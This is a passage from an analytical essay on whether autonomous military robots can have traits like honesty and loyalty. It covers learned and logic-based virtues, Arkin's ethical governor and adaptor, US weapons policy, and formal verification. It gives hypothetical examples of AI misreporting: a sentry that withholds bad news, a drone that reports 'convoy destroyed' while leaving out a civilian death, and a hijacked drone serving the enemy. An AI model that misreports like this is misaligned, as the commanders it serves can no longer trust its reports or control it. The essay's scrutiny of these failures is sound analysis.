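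Howard and Muntean illustrate the model with Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which the people in a nearly full boat must decide whether to take on any of the swimmers around it. They also briefly assess an extension that evolves the network's structure. The model is still far from a robot with a character. Muntean and Howard write only that the agent is "supposedly" able to handle new situations. Sorting actions into right and wrong also requires judgement, not conduct, so St Amant and colleagues' imaginary John, who knows right from wrong but cares about neither, could pass the same test.

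The choice of examples is just as important. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* cites a survey of American troops in the Iraq War, who admitted to committing, or seeing and not reporting, a number of war crimes that Howard calls "staggering". If typical soldiers behave like that, a machine that learns from them will learn some of it. Designers could select only good examples, but then they would be deciding what counts as good. Lin and colleagues identify the same problem with evolving moral machines. A rule that the most moral networks survive is useless until somebody can define "most moral" without circularity.

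A machine that learns fairness from examples can end up far from what its designers want. *Taking Principles Seriously* mentions a learning system trained on lay people's perceptions of fairness in matters such as racial discrimination. Such a system learns what people consider fair, including any prejudices they share.

### Virtues written in logic

Govindarajulu and colleagues instead write the acquisition of a virtue as a set of logical definitions, which a program can apply by proving theorems. They start from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarist theory. People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing its chemistry, because they know which stuff the word picks out. Zagzebski thinks they learn the word "honesty" in a similar way, by admiring particular people and studying what those people are like. The formal version has five steps:

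1. *Value.* Every state of the world has a numerical utility at each moment. Suppose an agent acts at time t. Let G(y) be the total utility, at a later moment y, of the states that the action starts, and L(y) the total utility of the states that it ends. The value of the action is [G(t+1) − L(t+1)] + … + [G(H) − L(H)], where H is the last moment that the calculation considers.
2. *Admiration.* One agent admires another's action if the action pleased it, and if it believes that the other agent performed the action and that the action's value is above zero.
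3. *Exemplar.* An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner once the learner has admired its actions at least n times.
4. *Trait.* A trait pairs a type of situation with a type of action. An agent has the trait if it has performed actions of that type in at least m situations, and the situation type is a generalisation of those situations.
5. *Learning.* If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, the learner adopts the trait and from then on performs the action whenever the situation arises.

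The program can generalise by comparing logical expressions and replacing the parts that differ with a variable. For example, if someone is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the program derives the rule that the person is honest when talking with anyone. It needs only a few examples, whereas a neural network usually needs many.

Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the definitions in a simulated marketplace, where sellers can describe goods as new or old, truthfully or falsely. An observer watches a seller accurately describe one new item and one old item. The researchers specify in the input that the observer regards the seller as an exemplar. From these facts, the program derives a trait for the observer that they call a form of honesty. When someone asks the observer about another item, it answers accurately. The program took 3.6 seconds to produce the answer.

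The simulation shows that a machine can copy a trait from two observed cases and apply it to a third, but not that it can identify whom to admire, since the researchers supplied that. The trait is also weaker than honesty, because it requires the observer to state something only when it believes that the statement is true and that making it has positive value. If a sentry robot learned this trait, and its utilities gave reporting bad news a negative value, it would have no reason to mention the farmer's lorry. The trait would not make the robot lie, but it would fail to make the robot report bad news when a commander most needed to hear it.

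The definition of a trait also has a gap, because it counts the situations in which a person told the truth but, as written, ignores those in which the same person lied. A seller who was honest with three customers and cheated thirty would still count as honest if m were three. A machine that learned the trait from this seller would be more honest than the seller, because step 5 requires it to act on the trait every time. But it would be honest with too many people. A sentry robot that had generalised from Jack and Jill to everyone would tell an enemy scout how much ammunition it had.

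An engineer could repair these faults by counting lies as evidence against a trait and limiting the listeners to friendly forces. The utilities are harder to repair because they determine which agents the machine treats as exemplars. If they reward cheerful reports, the machine will take a flatterer as its exemplar. Govindarajulu and colleagues call a person virtuous if enough agents regard that person as an exemplar, so a popular gang leader could count as virtuous. They acknowledge that they have not settled what the utilities are or where they come from, that the model does not handle uncertainty, and that it needs more realistic examples. The omission of uncertainty is serious because a military machine may have to report what it saw at night through a dirty lens.

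### A partial character for a military role

Lin and colleagues recommended combining written rules with learned habits. They thought rules alone would produce terrible results in situations nobody had foreseen, and a machine relying only on experience would have nothing to guide it in unfamiliar ones. They considered virtue ethics perhaps the most promising way to combine the two. The machine would learn the habits, and a written account of the virtues would help to evaluate and explain its actions.

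Lin and colleagues also thought virtue ethics suited soldiers because virtues depend on roles. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman but hardly matters in an auditor. They rejected proposals to make machines generally altruistic, because an army wants a robot that is fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and able to tell them apart. But they held that a true virtue must also contribute to human flourishing as a whole, so the lack of a conscience is not a virtue in a hitman, even if it helps him do his job. Their examples of virtues that belong to every role include honesty and justice but not loyalty, which fits John Kleinig's view that people owe loyalty only to some.

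They thought a fully virtuous robot was a long way off, so they advised the military to aim for a "virtuous partial character" and to send the robot only into situations where that character would work properly. For the time being, this meant programming the robot to obey the law of war and its rules of engagement, as a substitute for a full morality. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) points out problems with using ethical theories in machine design but still proposes a virtue-based framework for machine morality.

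A robot with a partial character depends heavily on the people who decide where to send it. A soldier in an unfamiliar situation can at least notice that it is unfamiliar and ask for orders. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so nobody could have recalled it even if they had seen that it was in a situation it could not handle.

### Opacity and copying

Lin and colleagues warned that habits learned by neural networks come without an explanation of why the machine chose an action. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed a component that blocks a weapon from firing unless coded constraints are satisfied, considers this a decisive fault. According to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he holds that a moral machine must at least be able to reconstruct its decisions and justify them morally. He objects that a robot relying on learned competence can do neither, and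 that its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do.

Howard replies that people are opaque too. They are somewhat unpredictable, and when pressed to justify a moral choice, they rationalise it after the fact. Howard asks why anyone should demand more of robots, and adds that researchers are already finding ways to make learning systems produce explanations. For certification, Howard would rely on demonstrations in realistic tests, as regulators do for aircraft control systems.

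The comparison with soldiers is a good defence of the claim that a machine can have a trait. The sergeant was honest or dishonest before anyone understood the sergeant's brain, and a robot likewise has dispositions whether or not an engineer can read them. But the comparison is much weaker against Arkin's objection, which is about what people can know about the robot and whether they should deploy it.

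After-the-fact rationalisation is a poor model for an honest machine. If a robot fires because of a shadow and then generates a plausible explanation that someone raised a rifle, the explanation will reassure an officer and hide the fault. An explanation is useful in this setting only if it identifies what caused the shot.

Copying is a larger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army posts 1,000 guards at checkpoints, and that each has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would make them fire on people who surrender in some unusual way. If the guards are people and their flaws are independent, about ten will have the flaw, and it is almost impossible that all 1,000 will. If the guards are instead copies of one robot with the same 1 percent chance, the expected number is still ten, but either none or all of them will have the flaw. The standard deviation, which measures how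 far the number typically is from its average, rises from about 3 to about 99.

Real soldiers are less independent than this. They share training, orders and sometimes prejudices, and whole units have committed massacres. But they also differ in upbringing and temperament, so one of them may refuse to take part or report the others. Identical robots facing the same situation provide no such check. An enemy who captures one robot can also test it at length and use any weakness they find against the rest, whereas a captured soldier's weaknesses reveal little about the rest of the army.

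Copying has advantages too, since engineers can put one robot through more tests than any soldier could endure and apply the results, and any repair, to all the others. An army could therefore know more about its robots than about its soldiers, provided the tests include unusual surrenders. But trusting one copy is in effect trusting them all, which is a reason to demand more evidence before deploying copies than an officer demands before trusting one sergeant. Howard's argument that humans are opaque too does not remove the need for that evidence.

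Writing the trait in logic makes some flaws easier to find. Anyone who reads the marketplace observer's rule can see the condition about positive value, while the same condition inside a neural network might go unnoticed. But if nobody reads the rule, its flaw will be shared as widely as one hidden in a network.

Howard answers the complaint that nobody agrees which morality to program by arguing that people should prize moral diversity among robots as they do among themselves. Such diversity is another possible remedy for this problem, though Howard does not apply it that way. An army could train several kinds of sentry on different cases and mix them, so that one flaw would be less likely to affect every checkpoint. The army would have to test each kind separately, and the mixture would help only if the kinds did not inherit the same flaw from similar data.

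## The case for specifying lawful conduct instead of character

An army that cannot agree on which morality to give its autonomous sentries could instead require them to obey the law of war and their orders, and leave honesty, loyalty and fairness to the people who build and command them. The Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?* summarises a talk in which the military ethicist George Lucas took roughly this position. He answered the title question with a definite "no", but thought it more useful to ask whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. His answer to that was "maybe".

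Lucas imagined a robotic submarine on reconnaissance meeting warships that might attack it. Human commanders in that position often have to consult their superiors before using force, and Lucas thought a robot was very unlikely to get more authority. Engineers would begin with easy missions, such as reconnaissance or guarding areas closed to people, and leave ground fighting in places like Afghanistan until much later. A robot could also risk not returning fire, since losing it matters less than losing a sailor.

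Lucas added that if robots ever judged the legal and moral side of war better than humans, armies should use them, because robots are never angry or racist and only follow rules. This argument applies better to weapons with fixed rules than to weapons that learn from examples, which can also learn the prejudices in them.

### Why conduct might be enough

Courts martial try soldiers for what they did. A racist soldier who attacks only lawful targets may have a bad character but has committed no war crime. If a court can demand only lawful conduct from a soldier, it is not obvious why an engineer should demand more from a drone.

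The law also has more authority than any account of character, because almost every state has accepted the Geneva Conventions, while philosophers still disagree about what loyalty is. A lawyer can decide whether a strike broke a rule without settling whether machines have beliefs. People can't shift the blame onto a robot that nobody credits with a character, so the officers who approved its rules and sent it on its mission remain responsible for the result.

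Sceptics and functionalists could both accept specifying lawful conduct instead of character as a policy for present weapons. Lin and colleagues recommended much the same as a stopgap. The policy becomes controversial when its supporters argue that engineers should go no further. It also depends on engineers being able to turn the law into instructions that a machine can follow, which Ronald Arkin has spent many years trying to do.

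### The ethical governor

The security writer Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the conclusion of Arkin's original technical report. Arkin wanted robots that would obey international law and also "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". He called the first steps very preliminary and said he hoped nobody would ever need such machines.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype that they tested in simulation. Its central component, the ethical governor, is a gate between the software that proposes what the robot should do and the weapons that would do it. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. The component works as follows:

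1. The robot's controller proposes an action. In the tests, its default was to attack any enemy target that it had identified.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, mission orders and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. If the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, a constraint interpreter compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
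4. If none applies, the interpreter looks for an obligation to use force, which can come only from the rules of engagement. Without one, the robot holds its fire.
5. If there is an obligation, a collateral damage estimator searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does little harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for the military gain, the robot does not attack.

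When the governor blocks an attack, it shows the operator which constraint caused the block. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor also sends friendly forces a request to take the target prisoner. It would therefore have stopped Sparrow's imaginary aircraft from bombing the surrendering column if the sensors had recognised the surrender.

In symbols, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the governor permits an attack only if this expression is true:

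A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

A is true if commanders have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition and each O is an obligation. P is true if the search finds a proportionate way to attack.

Under this rule, a single applicable prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations favour it. The rule also gives the robot no discretion. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can decide to let the enemy go, but the robot will fire whenever it has an obligation to do so, no prohibition applies and it has a proportionate way to fire.

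Arkin and colleagues admit that some people may see the lack of compassion as a serious fault in a battlefield robot. They reply that lawmakers have already written a good deal of compassion into the law of war, so a robot that strictly obeys the law exhibits compassion towards civilians and the wounded. One of their tests, loosely based on a real event, shows the limits of this reply. A drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and its controller proposes to attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. A soldier might have spared the mourners because they were mourning, but this prohibition protects the cemetery and would not have applied if they had buried their comrade in an open field.

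### Running the rule on a convoy

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, presents a harder case. A drone on a set flight path may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks only inside certain kill zones. In the second zone, it identifies an enemy convoy with a regional hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people to the north, and a lone parked taxi to the south. The controller tries to attack. The paper leaves the full discussion to Arkin's 2009 book, but the permission rule alone shows what the result depends on.

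A and D are true if an officer has accepted responsibility and the identification is certain enough. The obligations already need some interpretation, because the mission *authorises* the drone to attack convoys while the rule requires an obligation. The drone will never fire unless somebody rewrites "may attack" as "must attack".

The next check is whether the hospital is too close to the convoy. Arkin and colleagues write their prohibition on attacking near cultural sites as "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark", and a prohibition for hospitals could have the same form. Suppose, with invented distances, that the hospital is 150 metres from the convoy. If the programmers defined "proximity" as 200 metres, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack, but if they defined it as 100 metres, the drone goes on to compare weapons.

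Suppose also that the apartment building is 80 metres from the convoy and the taxi is 30 metres from it. A bomb that harms people within 100 metres would reach both. A missile that harms people within 40 metres would reach only the taxi, and if the drone aimed it 15 metres north of the convoy's centre, it would reach neither. This option is less likely to destroy the convoy, but the estimator may rank it highest, especially if the convoy is unimportant.

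Given the same facts, the governor may block an attack or allow it with precautions, depending on a distance that the law of war doesn't specify. The law protects the hospital, but whether an army may attack a target near it depends on the expected harm and the precautions available. A fixed distance will therefore sometimes be stricter than the law and sometimes laxer. Engineers can prove that the governor applies the 100-metre rule without error (verification) and still have chosen the wrong distance (a failure of validation).

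Missing evidence is a bigger problem. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately despite the fog of war, but concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. Their form of prohibition applies only if the software has detected something protected. If haze hides a hospital, no statement about a hospital reaches the interpreter and the prohibition has no effect. In some surroundings it would be safer to require positive evidence that nothing protected is nearby, although a drone with that rule would attack much less often.

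### The ethical adaptor

The governor acts before an attack, and Arkin's second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards. If the attack does more harm than predicted, the adaptor uses a number called guilt to restrict the robot's weapons. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot does not feel guilty and that the number only changes its behaviour.

The adaptor compares the damage that the robot observes after an attack with the damage that the governor predicted. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, or if operators criticise the robot, guilt rises. The increase is

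a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

The four β terms count friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows, and excessive damage to civilian buildings. Each σ is a weight, τ comes from the operator's criticism, and θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor a is smaller for more important missions. Guilt can only go up during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

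In one test, a robotic helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects serious damage to a nearby building. The weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for casualties beyond the allowance and 25 for excessive damage to buildings, and a is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance. The other terms are zero, so guilt rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or someone reviews the mission, but the robot can still fly reconnaissance.

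Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, so the weights prove little, but they do show what the mechanism measures. Of the 77 points before scaling, the two deaths themselves contribute 2, and the other 75 come from harm beyond what the robot expected or the target justified. If the robot had correctly predicted two deaths and the target had been important enough to allow them, guilt would have risen by at most 1.5. The adaptor responds mainly to mistakes in the robot's estimates, whereas a soldier who had knowingly and lawfully killed two civilians might feel guilty for the rest of their life. The adaptor also scales guilt by the mission's importance, so the same harm would add 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on an important one.

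The adaptor, which is meant to keep the robot within the law, also depends on somebody reporting the harm truthfully and accurately. In this test, people on the ground found the bodies. If they had not been there and the robot's own assessment had missed the dead, guilt would have risen by only 18.75, for the building.

### Readiness levels and the return of honour

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a way of grading weapons before an army deploys them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Two of the paper's four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

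The method starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so an "ethics knowledge graph" divides it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). These are divided into smaller claims until observations can support each one. In the convoy case, one branch might end with the claim that the drone can recognise a hospital through haze, which a simulator can test. The graph is a kind of assurance case, a structured argument that supports a broad claim with evidence.

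Three scores then determine a weapon's readiness:

- *Ethical difficulty* measures how demanding the mission is.
- *Ethical capability* rates the weapon on the basis of its design, its specified abilities and its test records.
- *Ethical activity* rates what the weapon does in simulation.

Evaluators fix the first two scores before the simulation starts. The simulator then generates many variants of the mission, so the third score can differ between variants. The paper does not give the function that combines the three.

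The result is an autonomous readiness level, which consists of a number and sometimes letters for each of the five principles. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal. A 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters indicate abilities beyond what the law requires. Arkin and colleagues suggest A for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about the justice of the war itself and D for help with difficult choices. A grade of 1B would mean that a weapon meets only the legal minimum but is also honourable.

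Arkin's governor began as a way to enforce the law, but the paper adds a virtue, honour, as an optional consideration. It explains honour through virtue ethics and argues that a lawful attack can still offend against justice or insult the character of the military. In that case, a force could attack more honourably or abandon the attack. Arkin and colleagues also discuss child soldiers, whom a soldier may lawfully shoot in self-defence but should perhaps treat differently, and lawful killings that create the next generation of enemies. They evidently think an army should want more from a weapon than legality.

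Double intention, the principle that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian deaths, moves in the opposite direction, from law to character. In the governor it is part of the permission rule, since the estimator has to search for the least harmful proportionate attack. In the readiness levels it is marked by an extra letter, A. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so the numbered level should cover at least part of what the A stands for. Since the same designers treated this requirement as law in one scheme and as character in the other, the distinction is less clear than the notation suggests.

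The numbers above 1 are also hard to interpret. An attack is either lawful or not, so a weapon cannot be 20 percent more lawful than the minimum. It could cause 20 percent fewer civilian casualties, but then the number would measure harm rather than lawfulness. The knowledge graph was still under development when the paper appeared, and the paper reports no readiness grades for actual weapons.

### Legal reviews of weapons

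Governments already have a duty to check new weapons against the law. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to Arkin and colleagues, 174 states have ratified the protocol. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish the result or let outsiders inspect its work.

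The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires similar reviews as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a preliminary legal review before most autonomous weapons enter formal development and a completed one before fielding. Reviewers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The requirement also covers modifications to existing weapons.

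Someone reviewing a rifle can ask whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering and leave the question of whom to shoot to the soldier's training and the courts. If a weapon selects its own targets, the reviewer must consider that question in advance. They need to know how often the weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, whether it recognises surrender, and in what light and weather those answers hold. Much of this information can come only from tests, and an update to the neural network can make the reviewer's findings obsolete.

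Defence officials are trying to speed up at least some of these reviews. Under a memo of 28 September 2026, lawyers should take no more than ten days after receiving the necessary information to review weapons that shoot down or disable drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar gun with a new mount, but it is very little time to question the test results of a system that has learned to recognise its targets.

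Even a thorough review covers only part of what a commander wants to know. A lawyer could approve the sentry that sends false reports all night, because a false report to one's own side does not make a gun an unlawful weapon. A language model that summarises reports for a headquarters may get no review, because Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, and it is debatable whether the broader phrase "means or method of warfare" covers software that only advises.

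### What American policy requires

According to the summary of Lucas's talk, US policy allowed robots to be autonomous or lethal but not both. The 2023 directive does not ban robots that are both. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators could do this by setting the target type, area and time before launch.

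Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or prompt an operator for instructions. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen do not need this approval. Neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the approval if there is an urgent military need.

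Some of this is precise enough for a specification. Testers can fly a drone past the edge of its area and see whether it breaks off. A drone without a radio link, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, would have to break off. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is or who decides. Until somebody defines that level, no test can show that a weapon allows enough human judgement.

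The definitions leave some uncertainty too. Under the directive, a drone that an operator sends against a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous, but one that may attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a "specific target group". Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update, at a time when there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

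Policy began to change in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy. (The Pentagon has used that name alongside the old one since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement over force, so it left the directive in place. But it requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic, and lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and requires the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Because the directive is not a statute, the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive senior approval.

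In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately cause such incidents. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public as of early December. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September.

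This history shows a weakness in specifications that refer only to lawful use. The requirement for human judgement comes from a policy that a president can order officials to rewrite in three months. A weapon built to do whatever is lawful need not meet that requirement, and if engineers also build it to follow current orders, its standards can change whenever the orders do.

### Lawful but disloyal, dishonest or unfair

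Suppose an enemy takes control of the drone above the convoy and turns it against the army that built it. The law of war applies equally to both sides, so the drone could lawfully attack that army's soldiers as long as it spared civilians and anyone who surrendered. The permission rule would not stop it either, because the enemy's officers could supply the authorisation in A and the obligations in O, and the governor would then work as designed for them. Whatever loyalty the drone has depends on whose authorisation counts, which the governor takes as given. Directive 3000.09 has separate requirements for cybersecurity and mechanisms against tampering, which are meant to protect that input.

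Now suppose the drone is still under its own army's control. It attacks the convoy, and the blast kills a driver asleep in the taxi. The attack may be lawful if the expected harm was proportionate. The drone then truthfully reports "convoy destroyed" but leaves out the taxi, so the officer believes no civilian died. The law of war forbids some ways of deceiving an enemy, but it mostly leaves reports to one's own commander to military discipline. Arkin's algorithm ends by instructing the system to report status but doesn't specify what the report must contain. The Pentagon apparently wants more than legality here too, since its January strategy requires AI models to give "objectively truthful responses".

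A series of attacks can be unfair even when each one satisfies the proportionality rule. Suppose a road runs between two villages and the drone attacks ten convoys on it over a month. Each time, it can aim so that the remaining risk falls on either the northern or the southern village, with the same expected harm. If the software settles ties by taking the first option on its list, the northern village bears the risk all ten times. The rule doesn't prevent this because it is applied to each attack separately, without regard to who bore the earlier risks. The adaptor keeps a running total only of the drone's guilt, not of which village suffered.

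A defender of the compliance view has a good reply to all three cases: commanders can write more orders. They can require the drone to accept commands only with a valid code, to list every person and vehicle within 100 metres of an attack, and to alternate between equal options. None of these orders requires the drone to have a character, and engineers can test whether it follows each one. This is probably the best way to build a weapon with a narrow task.

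But the orders work only for cases somebody foresaw. The list of people and vehicles would not include a burst water main that cuts off the hospital's water, but an honest soldier would report it because the commander would want to know. Commanders could add an order to report anything they would want to know, but that order is very close to the functionalist's definition of honesty. Orders become more like a specification of the trait as they are meant to cover more unforeseen cases.

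The alternative is a machine like Lucas's submarine, which asks a human whenever its instructions don't cover a situation. This leaves the judgement to people, and it is often the safest choice for decisions about force, since a weapon can usually hold its fire while it waits. But it requires a working radio link, and the machine has to recognise such situations. For example, a drone won't ask about a water main if it doesn't register the main as important.

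## What would count as proof of a trait

A drone that flies past a burst water main and reports nothing may have failed to detect it, detected it but given it no importance, or left it out because training had penalised reports of damage. The message log looks the same in all three cases. A sceptic thinks that no log, however long, could show that the drone is honest. For a functionalist, honesty is a standing tendency, so a log is evidence of it but covers only the cases that have come up. Someone who wants to specify only lawful conduct needs the log just to show whether the drone's reporting complied with the law and its orders.

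### Conduct and knowledge

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for helping to develop model checking, an automatic search through every state of a formal model to show that a property holds in all of them. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he divides the properties that make a machine trustworthy into two classes. Behavioural properties, such as whether a vehicle ever hits a pedestrian, concern only inputs and outputs, so an observer can define them without knowing what happens inside the machine. Cognitive properties depend on what the agent knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide.

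Sifakis gives the example of an agent that asserts that the Earth is flat. Anyone can establish that the statement is false, but whether the agent is lying depends on whether it knows better. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light may not know the rule or may have decided to take the risk. He writes the difference in formulas, again with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". An agent x is dishonest in asserting a statement p if

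says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

It acts irresponsibly in performing an action a if

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

N stands for the norms stored in the agent's knowledge base, and "right" is true only if those norms permit the action. If the agent performs an action without knowing that the norms prohibit it, Sifakis does not hold it responsible.

Under this definition, the drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is not lying. But the definition covers only lying, so it would also clear the guard who conceals the presence of a farmer's lorry by truthfully reporting "a vehicle approaching the gate". It would even clear a robot that reports "tank destroyed" without looking, since that robot doesn't know the report is false either. The excuse for ignorance is also too broad. A contractor could make a robot blameless by leaving N empty, so an army would have to specify which norms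 the robot must know and what it must find out before it acts.

A message log can show what an agent says, but applying the dishonesty formula also requires access to what the agent knows. Sifakis proposes an architecture that stores goals, norms and values explicitly, so that an engineer could examine them. Neural networks store what they have learned in millions of numerical parameters, and he considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to check their cognitive properties with current methods. He dismisses much of the work on "responsible AI" because it evaluates such properties by behaviour alone.

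He also argues that a responsible agent must be able to suffer the consequences of its actions, which is close to Robert Sparrow's argument about punishment. But the formula for dishonesty contains no term for suffering. A machine could satisfy the formula without feeling anything, and if its knowledge base were readable, an engineer could show that it had done so.

Officers cannot inspect what a sergeant knows, yet they still judge whether the sergeant is honest. Sifakis's discussion of driving tests contains a reply. An examiner who passes a human driver assumes that the driver also understands traffic rules, can guess what other drivers intend and will judge sensibly in situations the test did not include. A machine that drives the same route equally well gives the examiner no reason to assume any of this. The functionalist can accept this argument, because it concerns how much a good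 performance reveals. It shows that machines need more evidence than people do, but leaves open whether enough evidence of conduct would prove that a machine has a trait.

Sifakis appears to think that a machine's conduct alone would not prove it has a trait. He cites John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Yet he also writes that if developers equip a machine with norms against lying, a breach of those norms is a safety failure. For such machines, his position is close to that of people who would specify only conduct.

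### Proving a property of a program

Engineers can come closest to meeting Sifakis's demand if a machine decides by written rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers including Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher apply model checking to agent programs, which choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. The engineer writes a requirement as a formula, and the model checker checks whether every possible execution of the program satisfies it.

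Suppose that a sentry robot keeps a belief about what it has just shot at. With "believes" in place of "knows", one case of Sifakis's formula becomes a requirement:

□ ¬(says(sentry, armed) ∧ believes(sentry, ¬armed))

The box means "in every state the program can reach". The sentry must never report that a vehicle was armed while believing it was not.

In an invented version of the program, the sentry writes a report from its current belief after each shot. If the enemy is jamming the radio, it stores the report and sends it when the jamming stops. The belief has three possible values (armed vehicle, unarmed lorry or unidentified), the radio has two (working or jammed) and the store has four (empty or one of the three reports). The model therefore has at most 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 states, and the checker tries every event that could happen in each of them. It finds this sequence:

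1. The sentry fires at a shape that it takes for an armed vehicle.
2. The radio is jammed, so it stores the report "armed vehicle".
3. The smoke clears, the camera picks out a lorry, and the belief changes to "unarmed lorry".
4. The jamming stops and the sentry sends the stored report, which it now believes to be false.

A range test would find this fault only if somebody combined jamming with a change of belief. The engineers can make the sentry write a new report when the radio returns and then run the search again. If the checker finds no violation, they have proved that the modelled program never makes this false assertion contrary to its own belief, whatever order events come in. Evidence of a disposition has to cover conditions that have never occurred, which this proof does and range tests cannot, however many are run.

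The proof does not show that the sentry's beliefs are true. In the model, the camera may supply any belief at any time, so the result holds whatever the camera delivers. But if the neural network behind the camera labels a lorry "armed vehicle", the sentry will believe the label and report it, and the property will still hold. To include the camera in the proof, engineers would need a formal statement of which patterns of pixels show an armed vehicle. Nobody has one, which is why engineers train a network on examples. Charisi and colleagues add that formal verification of a learned component needs a symbolic representation of what it has learned, and that complete systems are probably too complex to verify in full.

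Engineers have made some progress in verifying learned components. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Engineers verified properties of the neural networks that interpret its sonar images. Proofs about such networks usually show that small changes to an image will not change its label. This guards against noise, but the label may still be wrong.

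Dennis and Fisher's work on ethical choice has a similar limit. Their agent receives a ranking of principles, with "do no harm" above "do not damage property", for example. Other software labels each available action with the principles it would violate, and the agent chooses the least unethical action. Suppose a drone that is losing power can land on a shed or in a field where a farmer is asleep. If the labelling software misses the farmer, the drone will choose the field, because landing there appears to violate no principles. A proof that the agent always chooses the least unethical action according to the labels would still be correct.

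### Counting failures

Testers run the whole machine, including its camera, so they can find mistakes that a proof about its rules doesn't cover. But they see only a sample of what the machine might do, and the size of that sample limits what they can conclude.

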